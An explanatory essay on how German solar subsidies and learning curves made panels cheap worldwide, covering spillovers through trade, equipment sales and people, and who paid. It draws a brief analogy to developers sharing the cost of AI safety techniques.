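# Who pays and who benefits when early adopters make a technology cheap: German solar subsidies and AI safety

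## Learning curves, spillovers and free-riding

When a government subsidises a technology that is still expensive, the first buyers pay a high price, and later buyers, many of them in other countries, pay much less. Solar power is the usual example. In the 2000s German electricity customers paid far more than the market price for power from solar panels, and buyers everywhere now get panels for a small fraction of what they cost then. A module, the finished panel traded worldwide, cost about $4.08 per watt of capacity to make in 2001 (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik 2018, *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*) and about 26 cents in 2023 (Baumgärtner and Farmer 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*). Most new panels now go to places far from Germany. The world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, close to two-thirds of it in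 China (International Renewable Energy Agency, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*).

Germany subsidized solar power through a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price, usually above the market price, for each unit of renewable electricity over many years. The country has had one since 1991, and its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 sharply raised the rate for solar power and fixed it for twenty years. The money went to whoever installed a panel, regardless of where it was made.

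German customers seem to have paid to make solar panels cheaper for the whole world. That depends partly on whether they caused the fall in cost, since panels might have become cheap without them. It also depends on what kind of good a lower cost is, and who can benefit from it without paying. Both questions also apply to AI safety techniques, where one developer may pay to make a method practical and its competitors may then adopt it.

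### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture, conjectured that the cost of building a given aeroplane in a given plant falls as a power of the number the plant has already built. Economists have since found the same pattern in many other products and call it the learning curve, the experience curve or Wright's law. In its simplest form it is

c = aK^(-b)

Here c is the cost of one unit, which for solar is usually one watt of module. K is cumulative production, the number of units anyone has ever made. The constant a is the cost when K equals one, and b sets how steeply the cost falls.

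When cumulative production doubles from K to 2K, the cost becomes a(2K)^(-b), which is 2^(-b) times what it was. Every doubling therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 - 2^(-b), called the learning rate. For solar modules it has been about 20 percent, which makes b about 0.32. If the industry has made 10 gigawatts of panels in all and a panel costs $1.00 per watt, the cost falls to 80 cents at 20 gigawatts, 64 cents at 40 gigawatts and 51 cents at 80 gigawatts. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold rise in cumulative production, the cost is 11 percent of the original.

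Each doubling requires more purchases than the one before. In the example, the step from $1.00 to 80 cents took 10 gigawatts of purchases, and the step from 64 to 51 cents took 40. Newbery (2018), in *Evaluating the case for supporting renewable electricity*, points out that doubling production from 1 gigawatt takes a far smaller subsidy than doubling it from 100. The buy-down cost, which is the total paid above the price of the established alternative until the new technology matches that price, therefore depends heavily on how early the buying starts. Newbery does not apply the formula literally, because factories need time to expand and know-how needs time to spread. A literal reading would mean buying as fast as possible if the technology will ever compete, and buying nothing if it never will.

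He also doubts that costs can fall almost to zero, and adds a minimum cost that holds however much is produced. Some technologies never follow the curve. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose costs have at times risen as the world built more of them.

### Did the purchases cause the fall?

A steady fall in cost as cumulative production grows does not show that buying panels made them cheap, as *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains. Falling costs can themselves raise production, because people buy more panels when they get cheaper. Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to how many panels have been made, such as a technique borrowed from another industry or a discovery in a public laboratory.

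Adding time or research spending to the statistical analysis barely helps isolate the effect of production on solar costs, because all three rose together. Cumulative solar capacity grew by 30 percent a year or more for decades. At a steady 30 percent, a 20 percent learning rate implies that costs fall by about 8 percent every year, so a simple time trend would produce the same line. Baumgärtner and Farmer use a time trend for their main solar forecast, and they note that forecasts from time and from cumulative production have roughly the same predictive power. Costs also began falling long before German demand took off. Kavlak and colleagues put the cost of a module at $29.07 per watt in 1980, seven times its level in 2001.

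Separating the effect of production on cost from the effect of time requires a case where orders jumped for reasons unrelated to cost and then stopped growing. Lafond and colleagues studied one such case, American arms production during the Second World War, when the needs of the war determined orders. They collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity and separate unit-cost data for more than 500 military products. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling as the total built rose. Across all the data, production experience and a general trend over time each account for about half of the decline in cost. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports the same result. This is the best evidence that purchases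 lower costs, though the effect varied greatly between products, and armoured cars are very different from solar cells.

Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for the cost of a solar module based on engineering and economic factors such as its efficiency, the price of silicon and the size of the factory. They filled it in for 1980, 2001 and 2012 and assigned each change in cost to a cause. Public and private research and development together account for 59 percent of the fall over the whole period, and economies of scale account for 22 percent. Learning by doing, narrowly defined as small improvements from repeating the same routine on the factory floor, accounts for only 7 percent, so "learning curve" is a slightly misleading name. Scale mattered more between 2001 and 2012, when Germany was buying. A typical factory's annual output grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts in those years, which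 explains 36 percent of the fall in cost over the same period.

Because large factories and company laboratories need customers, Kavlak and colleagues credit policies that enlarged the market with all of the scale and factory-floor effects and half of the research effect, or about 60 percent of the fall in cost. The one-half share for research is their assumption, based on rough shares of research spending. If company research had achieved nothing, the policies would still account for about a third of the fall. Both figures cover every country's policies over three decades, so Germany's share is smaller. It seems safe to say that subsidised demand caused a good deal of the fall in cost, but not that it caused all of it.

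### Panels, know-how and emissions

Economists call something a public good if one party can use it without leaving less for others, and if nobody can easily keep the others out. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing away from anyone else's, and if a town dims its lights, everybody nearby sees better whether or not they helped. A solar panel, by contrast, is a private good, because a panel on a roof in Munich cannot also be on a roof in Mumbai, and the seller hands it over only to someone who pays.

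Manufacturers have learned to make panels with less silicon. Between 1980 and 2012, on Kavlak and colleagues' figures, they cut the thickness of their silicon wafers from 500 to 180 micrometres and more than doubled the share of silicon that ended up in a wafer. This knowledge is only partly public. Many factories can use the same improved way of sawing silicon, but its inventor can keep copyists out for a while with patents or secrecy. Newbery thinks the makers of renewable equipment mostly fail to keep such knowledge to themselves because competition is too intense, so their experience lowers costs for whoever produces next. A big factory, by contrast, belongs to its owner, and other people gain from its economies of scale only through lower prices, and only if they can import the panels.

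A household in Brazil that buys a cheap solar panel today benefits from decisions Germany made twenty years ago. That benefit is a spillover, a gain or loss to someone who neither paid for nor chose the action that caused it.

Free-riding is a narrower term than spillover. A country free-rides if it enjoys a benefit that others pay for while contributing less than it would if the benefit depended on its own payment. A rich country that held back in 2004 because Germany was already paying was free-riding. A poor country that could never have afforded to subsidise solar power in 2004, and buys panels now because they are cheap, receives a spillover but is not free-riding. A government can tax free-riders within its own borders, but Barrett points out that no world government exists to tax countries, so their contributions are voluntary.

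German solar subsidies lowered the cost of solar technology and, by putting panels into use, avoided some carbon dioxide emissions from power stations. Both effects are public goods, and people who argue about the subsidies often conflate them.

Avoided emissions depend on how much electricity a panel generates, which depends on the weather. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the usual output of solar panels at 10 to 25 percent of what they would produce at full power around the clock, depending on the country. Germany is near the bottom of that range. A panel there avoids perhaps half the emissions it would avoid in a desert, if it displaces the same fuel, but it adds the same amount to K. Even if German roofs were an expensive place to cut emissions, that does not show whether the subsidies were a good way to make panels cheap. In his calculation, Newbery treats learning and avoided emissions as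 separate grounds for a subsidy, because nobody pays producers for the learning they pass on and the price of carbon is lower than the damage it does.

### Barrett's three kinds of global public good

How hard it is to get countries to supply a global public good depends on how their contributions combine. In his 2007 book *Why cooperate?*, Barrett distinguishes three cases.

A single best effort needs only one country to supply it. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines with American money and for American patients, and the rest of the world has used them ever since. Let C be the total cost of such a good and B1 the benefit to the country that gains most from it. If B1 is greater than C, that country will probably supply the good, even without help. If C is greater than B1 but smaller than all countries' combined benefits, the good is still worth having, but countries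 will have to coordinate to get it. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, adds that the good may not be supplied even when B1 is greater than C, because leaders would rather let another country that could also afford it pay.

With a sum of efforts, which Barrett's book calls an aggregate effort, the outcome depends only on the total. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the standard example, since a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Each country weighs the cost of its own cuts against its small share of the benefit, and so cuts too little. One country's cuts can also lead others to cut less, for instance when polluting industry moves abroad.

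A weakest-link good depends on whoever does least. As long as smallpox survived in any one country, all the others had to keep guarding against it. Eradication cost about $100 million in international aid and has saved about $1.35 billion a year, but failure in a single country would have wasted the effort.

Avoided emissions are clearly a sum of efforts, and the lower cost of solar panels seems to be one too, because K counts every panel no matter who bought it. *The dynamics of technology diffusion and the impacts of climate policy instruments* (Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, 2013) accordingly describes a "classic collective action problem" in which the cost of new energy technologies may fall far enough only when most of the world's nations deploy them together.

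A single country can lower the cost of panels more than that suggests if it buys early. When the world has made 1 gigawatt of panels, a country that buys one more gigawatt lowers the cost by 20 percent by itself, compared with about 0.03 percent once the world has made 1,000 gigawatts. If purchases cause only half of the decline, as in the wartime data, the 20 percent becomes about 10, but the contrast is just as large. The effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide does not depend on earlier emissions in a comparable way. One rich country can therefore do for a young technology what would later take most of the world, so lowering the cost of panels is closer to a single best effort than the formula first suggests.

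Other countries also react differently to emission cuts and to cheaper panels. Germany's cuts may have given its neighbours a reason to cut less, while cheaper panels gave them a reason to buy more, but also to leave the subsidising to Germany.

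## How cost reductions pass from one country to another

In 2003, Chinese exports made up less than 1 percent of the solar products shipped worldwide. By 2010, Chinese factories could make more than five times as many panels as German ones, and almost half of Germany's solar imports came from China. *The Co-evolution of Policy, Market and Industry in the Solar Energy Sector* (Quitzow, 2013) describes how the two countries' industries came to depend on each other in those years. German customers had paid for the panels, and much of the ability to make them cheaply ended up in China.

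Reductions in the cost of solar power spread between countries through trade in finished panels, through the movement of machines, engineers and research results, and through competition, which pushed prices down for buyers everywhere. Different people receive the money on each route, and a government or company that wanted to keep the gains at home would have to block each route differently.

### Panels

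The simplest way to pass cost reductions to another country is to export the panels. The manufacturer is paid, and the buyer benefits from what the manufacturer has learned without having to learn it too. Nahm (2023), in *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?*, reports that several Chinese firms entered the business from 2004, when Germany improved its subsidies and world demand rose. China had no national subsidy for installing panels until 2009, so its manufacturers had to sell more than 90 percent of their output abroad. In 2007 they made 1,340 megawatts of modules, while Chinese customers installed 20 megawatts.

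European subsidies, rather than Germany's alone, drew in the Chinese solar industry, though Germany's were the steadiest. Yingli, one of the largest Chinese producers, earned 64 percent of its revenue in Spain in 2007, when Spain had a generous subsidy of its own, and 63 percent in Germany in 2009.

Tariffs can block this route, and so can buyers' distrust. German investors who expected twenty years of guaranteed payments needed panels that would keep working, and the new Chinese manufacturers had no reputation. According to Quitzow, the Chinese companies first made panels for German manufacturers to sell as their own and supplied the developers of solar projects. They targeted homeowners only after the German testing bodies TÜV and VDE had certified their products. For some large European solar parks, independent auditors checked the panels one by one.

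### Production lines

Importing solar panels gives a country cheaper electricity, but importing the machines that make them can also turn it into a competitor. Nahm reports that Centrotherm, a German maker of production lines, was already selling to Chinese customers in 2000, and that other equipment makers from Germany, Italy and the United States did the same. From 2006 Centrotherm and its German rival Schmid also offered turnkey lines, complete sets of machines that a buyer with little expertise could run. The seller usually guaranteed the machines' performance, so it had to help the customer start production. In 2009 five of the six largest suppliers of turnkey lines were German.

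Part of the knowledge in these machines came from solar manufacturers. Hoppmann (2018), in *The Role of Interfirm Knowledge Spillovers for Innovation in Environmental Technologies*, explains that the equipment makers worked closely with solar manufacturers in their home countries and built what they learned into their products. They then sold the machines to companies that had played no part in developing them. German cell makers whose engineers had helped to get the process right received nothing from these sales and now faced competitors with the same machines.

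German machine builders took in €2.5 billion from the solar industry in 2010, according to a German government commission that Hoppmann quotes. They earned 85 percent of it abroad, and 74 percent of the exports went to Asia, so Asian customers paid them about €1.6 billion that year. The equipment makers were among the industry's biggest spenders on research, so some of that money paid for better machines.

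Japanese manufacturers tried to keep their technology from spreading through equipment sales. They relied less on outside suppliers, built equipment of their own and limited its export. But export limits work only if nobody else sells similar equipment, and Chinese firms could buy German, Italian and American machines instead.

### People and research

Scientists who had trained abroad founded many of the early Chinese solar companies. The most important source was the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Shi Zhengrong, the founder of the manufacturer Suntech, took his doctorate there, and its graduates took senior technical posts at Yingli and JA Solar. Chinese manufacturers also hired experienced staff from foreign companies. LDK Solar, for example, recruited an entire research team from GT Solar, an American equipment maker. Quitzow found that people returning from Germany played no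 major role.

When an engineer moves to another country, the new employer pays the engineer's salary, and whoever paid for the training usually gets nothing. Governments can limit who studies or works in their laboratories, but they can do little about what people already know.

Research results move even more easily. A published paper costs almost nothing to anyone who can use it. A patent stops others from copying an invention without a licence, but it also requires the inventor to publish how it works, so competitors can learn from it. The University of New South Wales licensed technology to Chinese manufacturers and set up research partnerships with them. Some of these partnerships put inventions patented decades earlier into production. ECN, a Dutch energy research centre, began making similar agreements around 2008.

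German research institutes mostly did not help Chinese firms. They depended on government money, and researchers told Quitzow of a tacit agreement not to pass technology to foreign industry. This probably made little difference, since the Australians and the Dutch were willing to help. Some large German manufacturers also helped Chinese firms meet international quality standards, hoping for joint ventures that never came about.

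Chinese engineers then improved on what they had acquired. Chinese laboratories generally lagged behind foreign ones in efficiency, the share of sunlight's energy that a cell turns into electricity. But Nahm writes that by 2007 Chinese factories were mass-producing cells at least as efficient as their competitors'. Manufacturers also cut costs by partly automating production and buying cheaper equipment from Chinese suppliers. They did this with little formal research of their own. In 2008 the leading firms spent well under 1 percent of their turnover on it.

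### How much firms learned from one another

Hoppmann tried to measure how much solar companies benefit from each other's knowledge. He used data from 2000 to 2011 on 23 listed makers of silicon solar cells, which together held about 46 percent of the world market in 2011. He estimated each company's cost per watt from its selling price and gross profit margin.

He measured a company's knowledge by adding up its past research spending, assuming that a fifth of the accumulated knowledge becomes obsolete each year and that research takes three years to affect costs. He measured the knowledge of all the other firms using estimates of the industry's research spending, with a five-year delay. He then followed each company over time, controlling for public research, the price of silicon, exchange rates and either the company's production experience or the size of its factories.

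When other firms' knowledge was 1 percent greater, a company's cost per watt was about 1.1 percent lower. Hoppmann detected no direct effect from a company's own research. Companies that did more research or bought more equipment did seem to gain more from outside knowledge, though the equipment result held up better when he varied his assumptions. At the 2011 average cost of $1.04 per watt, the other firms would have had to spend $469 million on research to lower one company's cost by a cent per watt, but every other company that could absorb the same knowledge would also have saved about a cent.

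These results are open to the same doubt as the learning curve. In any given year the knowledge of "all other firms" is nearly the same for every company, and it grew over the period, so anything else that steadily lowered costs could produce the same pattern. Hoppmann added a time trend as a check and the results changed little, which reduces the doubt but does not remove it. He also had no breakdown of company research by country. The study supports the view that solar firms learned a great deal from one another and that machines helped carry the knowledge, but the evidence that this knowledge went from Germany to China comes from the equipment sales and the interviews.

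### Competition

Buyers benefit from a more efficient factory only when the price falls. A manufacturer can keep its savings as profit while its customers have no other supplier, but by 2010 solar customers had plenty to choose from. Trina, another large Chinese producer, raised its capacity for making modules from 600 megawatts in 2009 to 2,400 in 2012, but made 1,720 megawatts of modules in 2012. Chinese solar factories as a whole ran at just under half of their capacity in 2011. Chinese banks and local governments helped finance the expansion, and manufacturers cut prices to win customers.

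Buyers worldwide benefited, while the manufacturers' shareholders and lenders took losses. Suntech went bankrupt in 2013. Manufacturers had been selling at a loss, but prices did not go back up after the weaker firms closed because production costs also kept falling. The price war may still have slowed some kinds of progress. Nahm argues that thin profits made it hard for existing manufacturers to invest in new technology, and that cheap conventional panels kept newer designs out of the market.

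Quitzow (2015) argues in *Solar Energy in Germany and China* that without the fall in module prices, German households and project developers could not have earned enough to install as many panels as they did in 2009 and 2010. He also points out that by 2014 China was installing more than 10 gigawatts a year and Germany less than 2.

### Costs that stay local

*Estimating the Learning Curve of Solar PV Balance-of-Systems for Over 20 Countries* (2017) divides the cost of a solar installation into the module and the "balance of system", which covers everything else needed to make it work, such as cables, mounts and labour. Permits, financing and finding customers also add to the cost.

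Many reductions in non-hardware costs do not pass from one country to another. From 2007 Chinese modules sold for 30 to 45 euro cents per watt less than European ones, yet in 2010 a complete solar system cost more in China than in Germany. Quitzow suggests this was because the Chinese market was too small, its subsidies gave installers little reason to cut costs, and installers faced little local competition. American households can buy panels on a world market, but *The structure of technological learning* notes that the non-hardware costs of a rooftop system remain much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

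Installers' costs seem to fall with practice, but it is hard to say by how much. Subtracting the price of the hardware from a customer's bill leaves the installer's profit as well as its costs, and an installer may accept a low profit at first to gain experience. *Learning-by-Doing in Solar Photovoltaic Installations* (Bollinger and Gillingham, 2013, revised 2023) uses a model of supply and demand to separate profit from costs, applied to every solar installation in California between 2002 and 2012. Learning lowered non-hardware costs by only about 12 cents per watt, and little of it passed from one installer to another. Bollinger and Gillingham conclude that efficiency alone hardly justifies California's subsidies. The programme covered its cost only when they added the environmental benefits to the gain in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay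 and what they paid.

Other estimates are higher. *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry*, which covers more than 50,000 home systems installed in California between 2008 and 2013, reports that installers' costs fall with experience and that average costs dropped by 65 percent. Menzilcioğlu (2025), in *Equity in Transition*, uses the dates when new American subsidies took effect to isolate the purchases they caused. She finds that each doubling of installed capacity lowers the cost of a home system by about 7 percent, compared with about 20 percent for modules.

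Nobody has settled how much installers learn, but most of what they learn is useful only locally. A roofer in Fresno who gets faster does not make a roofer in Bavaria faster. If Bollinger and Gillingham are right that even Californian installers learn little from each other, installers abroad presumably learn even less from them. Similarly, a town that simplifies its permit procedure saves money for its own residents, but not for residents of other towns unless those towns adopt the procedure too. A bank that has lent against Germany's guaranteed tariff for years may also know little about the risks of a solar loan in Brazil.

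### What local learning leaves for others

In *The structure of technological learning*, published in April 2026, Mohamed Atouife and Jesse Jenkins of Princeton University calculated how much difference local learning makes. Their example is water electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The splitting happens in a stack, which factories can mass-produce much as they do solar modules. Most of the capital cost comes from the rest of the project, which includes compressors, tanks and other equipment, as well as design, permits and construction.

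Atouife and Jenkins project each cost with the usual learning curve, using installed capacity as the measure of cumulative production. They model global learning, where costs depend on capacity worldwide, and local learning, where each region's costs depend only on its own capacity. In a mixed case, the cost of the surrounding equipment depends on worldwide capacity and the cost of design and construction on local capacity. They assume a learning rate of 10 percent for all costs outside the stack, half the rate for the stack.

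They estimate that if learning is local, the United States has to install about 54 gigawatts and spend about $64 billion to bring these non-stack costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt there. If learning is global, the world has to install about 189 gigawatts and spend about $224 billion to bring US costs down to the same level.

Bringing costs down takes more total spending if learning is global than if it is local, but the United States would pay less because other countries would share the bill. The same proportional fall in costs takes the same number of doublings of capacity in both cases, but the world starts from a base 3.5 times as large. In the forecast that Atouife and Jenkins use for 2030, the United States installs about a tenth of the world's new capacity. At that share it would pay about $22 billion, roughly a third of the bill under local learning. Under global learning it could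 also buy nothing and still get cheaper plants, as long as others kept buying, whereas under local learning a country's costs don't fall while it waits, however much others build.

Such calculations depend heavily on the size of the starting base. One type of stack, which uses a membrane, costs about $600 per kilowatt. Halving that cost takes about $60 billion of purchases if learning is shared across all 24 gigawatts of existing stacks, but about $3 billion if it comes only from the 1 gigawatt of that type. The smaller figure does not mean that separate learning is efficient, because buyers then have to pay for each type's doublings of capacity in every region.

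The projected American cost in 2030 is about $215 per kilowatt higher if learning is local rather than global. For a plant that runs half the time, this adds about 41 cents per kilogram of hydrogen, while hydrogen made from natural gas often costs about a dollar per kilogram. In China the difference is almost zero because the same costs are already low there.

The figures depend on the assumptions and do not establish which one is right. Atouife and Jenkins assumed the 10 percent learning rate rather than measuring it, and they also try 5 and 15 percent. They think either view of the non-stack costs can be defended, with equipment more likely than construction to get cheaper worldwide. The division can also change. A supplier that sells a complete plant in standard units leaves less for local engineers to design, and a developer that works in many countries can carry experience from one to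 another.

The larger the share of a technology's cost that goes on traded, standardised parts, the more an early buyer's spending helps others. Buyers abroad cannot benefit directly from a cheap part they cannot import, and a manufacturer that redesigns a part for every customer learns less that it can use for the next one. Suppose a solar system costs $4 per watt, half for the module and half for local work. Half of an early buyer's money then helps make modules cheaper for everyone, and if the module's price halves, the whole system costs 25 percent less in a country that has never installed one. Once the module costs 20 cents and the local work still costs $2, halving the module's price again saves that country less than 5 percent.

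## What German electricity customers paid and who benefited

A German household that put solar panels on its roof in 2008 still gets close to 50 cents for every kilowatt-hour it sells to the grid, a rate guaranteed until 2028. The average wholesale price in 2025 was 8.9 cents, according to SMARD's *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026). Until 2022, other electricity customers covered the difference through a surcharge on their bills under the Renewable Energy Sources Act (EEG). Taxpayers have covered it since 2023, according to the German grid operators' *EEG financing requirements 2026* (2025).

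### Tariffs and yearly costs

The rate depends on when the owner installed the panels. Panels from before 2009 earned nearly 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, and new ones earned about 10 cents by the mid-2010s, according to figures from the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, cited in Morris's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV*. *Is Germany's Energy Transition a case of successful Green Industrial Policy?* (Pegels and Lütkenhorst, 2014) puts the average rate at 53 cents in 2005 and about 30 cents in 2013. Under a draft law for 2027, new installations of 25 kilowatts or more would receive 6.2 cents and smaller ones would receive no premium, according to BDEW, the association of German energy and water companies, which opposes the cut for small systems.

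Each rate lasts twenty years, so the bill depends on how many panels Germans bought while the rate was still high. *Germany's Energiewende* (Andor, Frondel and Vance, 2017) gives the yearly cost of solar support after subtracting the market value of the electricity.

| Year | Solar capacity (gigawatts) | Net cost in that year (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2004 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2008 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
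| 2010 | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| 2012 | 33.0 | 7.9 |
| 2015 | 39.8 | 9.4 (forecast) |

Two-thirds of the panels Germany had in 2015 went up in four years, from 2009 to 2012. Panel prices were falling faster than the government had expected, so the tariff became very profitable. Pegels and Lütkenhorst report that new installations ran at twice the government's target. The tariff guarantees for panels installed in those years run out between 2029 and 2032.

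In 2015 the surcharge for all renewable power was 6.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about a fifth of what households paid for electricity. Solar accounted for about 45 percent of the cost, so a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours paid roughly €96 that year to support solar power. pv magazine's *German renewables surcharge to rise 8% next year* (2016) reported that the surcharge would rise to 6.88 cents in 2017. Energy-intensive companies were largely exempt from it. In 2013 households used about a quarter of Germany's electricity and paid 35 percent of the surcharge, while industry used almost half and paid 30 percent.

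### Why the totals differ

Published totals for German solar support range from about €50 billion to well over €100 billion, and people sometimes quote €400 billion. The figures differ mostly because they count different things.

Morris's figure of about €10 billion a year for solar is gross, while the figures in the table subtract what the electricity sold for. If a panel owner receives 30 cents for a kilowatt-hour that sells for 5 cents, the gross payment is 30 cents and the net cost is 25 cents.

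Totals also differ in the years they cover. Customers paid a net €54 billion between 2000 and 2015. Andor and colleagues also cite an estimate of more than €110 billion for all the panels installed in those years, about half of which Germany still owed at the end of 2015. The €400 billion figure is their rough estimate for all renewable energy, including wind and biomass, over the following two decades. They assumed that the net cost would stay at about €20 billion a year, although they expected it to rise. In 2025 the federal government paid €16.5 billion.

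That last number comes from the grid operators' accounts, *Aktuelle Angaben der Übertragungsnetzbetreiber zu den Einnahmen- und Ausgabenpositionen* (2025). In 2025 the operators paid €18.5 billion to owners of renewable plants of all kinds and earned €2.3 billion by selling power. The two amounts do not cover the same electricity, because many large plants sell their own power and receive only a top-up. For 2026 the operators expect to need €16.2 billion.

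The accounts do not separate solar from the rest, but forecasts allow an estimate. The grid operators assume that about 52 terawatt-hours of solar power will earn a fixed tariff averaging 18 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026. BEE, the German renewable energy industry's association, expects 47 terawatt-hours at 19 cents in its *EEG-Prognose 2026 und EEG-Mittelfristprognose 2026-2030* (2025). Either way, the gross payment is about €9 billion. After subtracting the market value each expects, the net cost is about €6.5 billion on the operators' assumptions and €7.5 billion on BEE's. Top-ups paid to larger solar plants add to this.

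The net cost has stayed high partly because solar power now sells for less than other electricity. Solar panels all produce during the same sunny hours, which lowers the price in those hours. Horn (2026) puts the market value of solar power at 102 percent of the average wholesale price in 2018 and 65 percent in 2025. Horn apparently averages the twelve monthly figures, so December, when panels produce little, counts as much as June. BEE's figure for January to October 2025 is 48.5 percent. The owner of an old panel still receives the same tariff, so the panel's net cost rises as the market value falls.

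The net cost overstates what Germans as a group lost. Low prices at sunny hours help whoever buys electricity then, but they also widen the gap between the tariff and the market price. Part of the money also stayed in Germany. Pegels and Lütkenhorst explain that a tariff has to cover the cost of making solar electricity plus a return for investors' risk, and that this return is a transfer from electricity customers to panel owners. Steinbacher and Pahle (2015) report in *Leadership by diffusion and the German Energiewende* that citizens own about half of Germany's renewable capacity. German roof owners were therefore among the first to benefit, while tenants paid the surcharge but had no roof to put panels on.

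But the figures leave out some costs. Andor and colleagues point out that Germany also has to extend its grid and keep conventional power stations ready for dark, windless days.

### What Germany wanted

The 2012 version of the Renewable Energy Sources Act listed its aims as a sustainable energy supply, climate and environmental protection, lower energy costs for the economy and better renewable technology. Ministers also spoke of jobs, less imported fuel and a leading position for German companies in world markets.

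According to Morris, Hermann Scheer, a member of parliament who championed the law, told parliament in 2000 that Germany was responsible for climate change and should not think only of itself, and also that "we have to get the industry moving here." Morris concludes that making solar power cheap for the world was intentional. Scheer's words show a sense of duty towards other countries, but they do not show that he planned to make panels cheap for them. The best-known statements to that effect came later, when prices had clearly fallen. In 2014 the American energy expert Hal Harvey said the Germans "were buying a price decline", and a German analyst called it "a gift to the world".

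Steinbacher and Pahle looked for motives in all 77 debates that the German parliament held between the 2013 election and early January 2015. They searched for words such as "frontrunner" and "follower" and found 133 relevant statements by 55 members. Climate protection was by far the most common reason for wanting Germany to lead, and members rarely mentioned economic gain. Vice-chancellor Sigmar Gabriel said Germany had wanted to gain followers. The statements are good evidence of what politicians said in 2014 but weaker evidence of why their predecessors voted for the tariff in 2000 or raised it in 2004, because by 2014 German panel makers were already in trouble and few politicians had a reason to bring up industrial gains.

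Customers paid the same tariff whether the panels were German or imported. The law could have favoured German panels, which suggests that helping German industry was not its only aim. The government seems to have expected that a large home market would be enough to build a strong industry.

### What became of German panel makers

Germany's share of world exports of solar cells and panels rose to about 15 percent in 2008. By 2012 it had fallen below 10 percent, and the value of its exports had almost halved in two years, according to Pegels and Lütkenhorst. Their trade statistics group solar cells with light-emitting diodes, so the shares are approximate, but the trend is clear. China had taken the lead by 2010, with help from its own government. SolarWorld, the largest German manufacturer, declared insolvency in May 2017.

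Employment in the German solar industry also fell, from 110,900 people in 2011 to 87,800 in 2012. These figures include installers and maintenance workers. They are gross figures, so they do not subtract jobs that may have been lost elsewhere because of higher electricity prices. Most of the decline was in manufacturing and installing new systems, while jobs in operating and maintaining existing systems rose from 7,600 to 8,900.

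Companies that sold to panel makers or supplied other parts of solar power systems did much better. In 2011 German firms held about half of the world market for solar manufacturing equipment and 35 percent of the market for inverters, which convert a panel's direct current into the alternating current used by the grid.

Germany's wind industry fared better than its solar industry under the same law, which paid much lower rates for wind power. Germany's share of world wind turbine exports rose from 10 percent in 2004 to almost 50 percent in 2012. Turbine makers could draw on the country's long experience in heavy engineering. Pegels and Lütkenhorst also suggest that solar manufacturing is easier to move abroad than wind manufacturing. Between 1990 and 2010, Germany accounted for 44 percent of the world's installed solar capacity but only 12 percent of solar patents, while its share of wind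 patents was larger than its share of wind capacity.

### Contribution or mistake?

Defenders and critics of the subsidies largely agree on what they cost but disagree about what Germany got for the money. Using a thought experiment about a country that entered the market only in 2014, Buchholz, Dippl and Eichenseer (2019), in *Subsidizing renewables as part of taking leadership in international climate policy*, estimate the price of the technological progress that Germany encouraged at between €112 billion and €122 billion. That is close to the critics' figure of more than €110 billion.

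Buchholz and colleagues argue that a country can lead on climate by making clean technology cheaper as well as by cutting its own emissions. They credit the fall in panel prices to subsidised demand, above all Germany's, and to the spread of technology and policy to other countries, especially China. *The Birth of a Power Source*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, makes the same case, arguing that no single company was large enough to pay for the early part of the learning curve and that Germany had paid "the bill for everybody else". Its prediction that Germany would end up with a strong solar industry turned out to be wrong for panels.

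The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg took the opposite view in an article for Project Syndicate the same year. He calculated that $130 billion in subsidies would cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 8 million tonnes a year for twenty years and delay global warming by 23 hours. He said Germany was paying about $1,000 per tonne when the European carbon price was $8, and that many of the jobs it paid for were in China. He argued that governments should pay for research first and buy panels in large numbers later.

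Lomborg's numbers were too pessimistic, but correcting them does not change his point about German emissions. His totals imply a cost of about $800 per tonne of CO2 avoided. His estimate of 8 million tonnes avoided matches what Pegels and Lütkenhorst report for 2010, and their figure for 2012 is 21 million, assuming that solar power mostly replaced coal. Dividing the net cost in 2012 by those savings gives about €380 per tonne, still far above the carbon price. Solar power has grown a great deal since Lomborg wrote that it supplied 0.3 percent of Germany's total energy. It supplied about 18 percent of the country's electricity in 2025, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics to surpass lignite and natural gas in 2025*, though electricity is only part of total energy use.

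Lomborg adds that German panels may not have reduced emissions at all, as do Andor and colleagues. The European Union caps emissions from power stations and factories and lets companies trade allowances under the cap. When German solar power replaces coal, the power company can sell the allowances it no longer needs, which lets someone else in Europe emit more. This is a serious objection as long as the cap stays the same. Pegels and Lütkenhorst reply that cheaper allowances make it easier for governments to agree on a tighter cap, which is plausible but hard to check.

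However, the cap covers only Europe, and a cheaper panel that replaces coal power in India reduces emissions outside it. Lomborg's cost per tonne does not count those reductions. Andor and colleagues call the environmental benefits minor, but they say that measuring them was beyond the scope of their analysis. They show convincingly that German solar power was an expensive way to cut German emissions, but they hardly address the argument that Buchholz and colleagues make.

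Lomborg advised doing research first. If laboratories could have made panels cheap without a large market, Germany wasted most of the money it spent on solar subsidies. Research accounted for more than half of the fall in module costs, but companies that expected to sell panels did much of that research.

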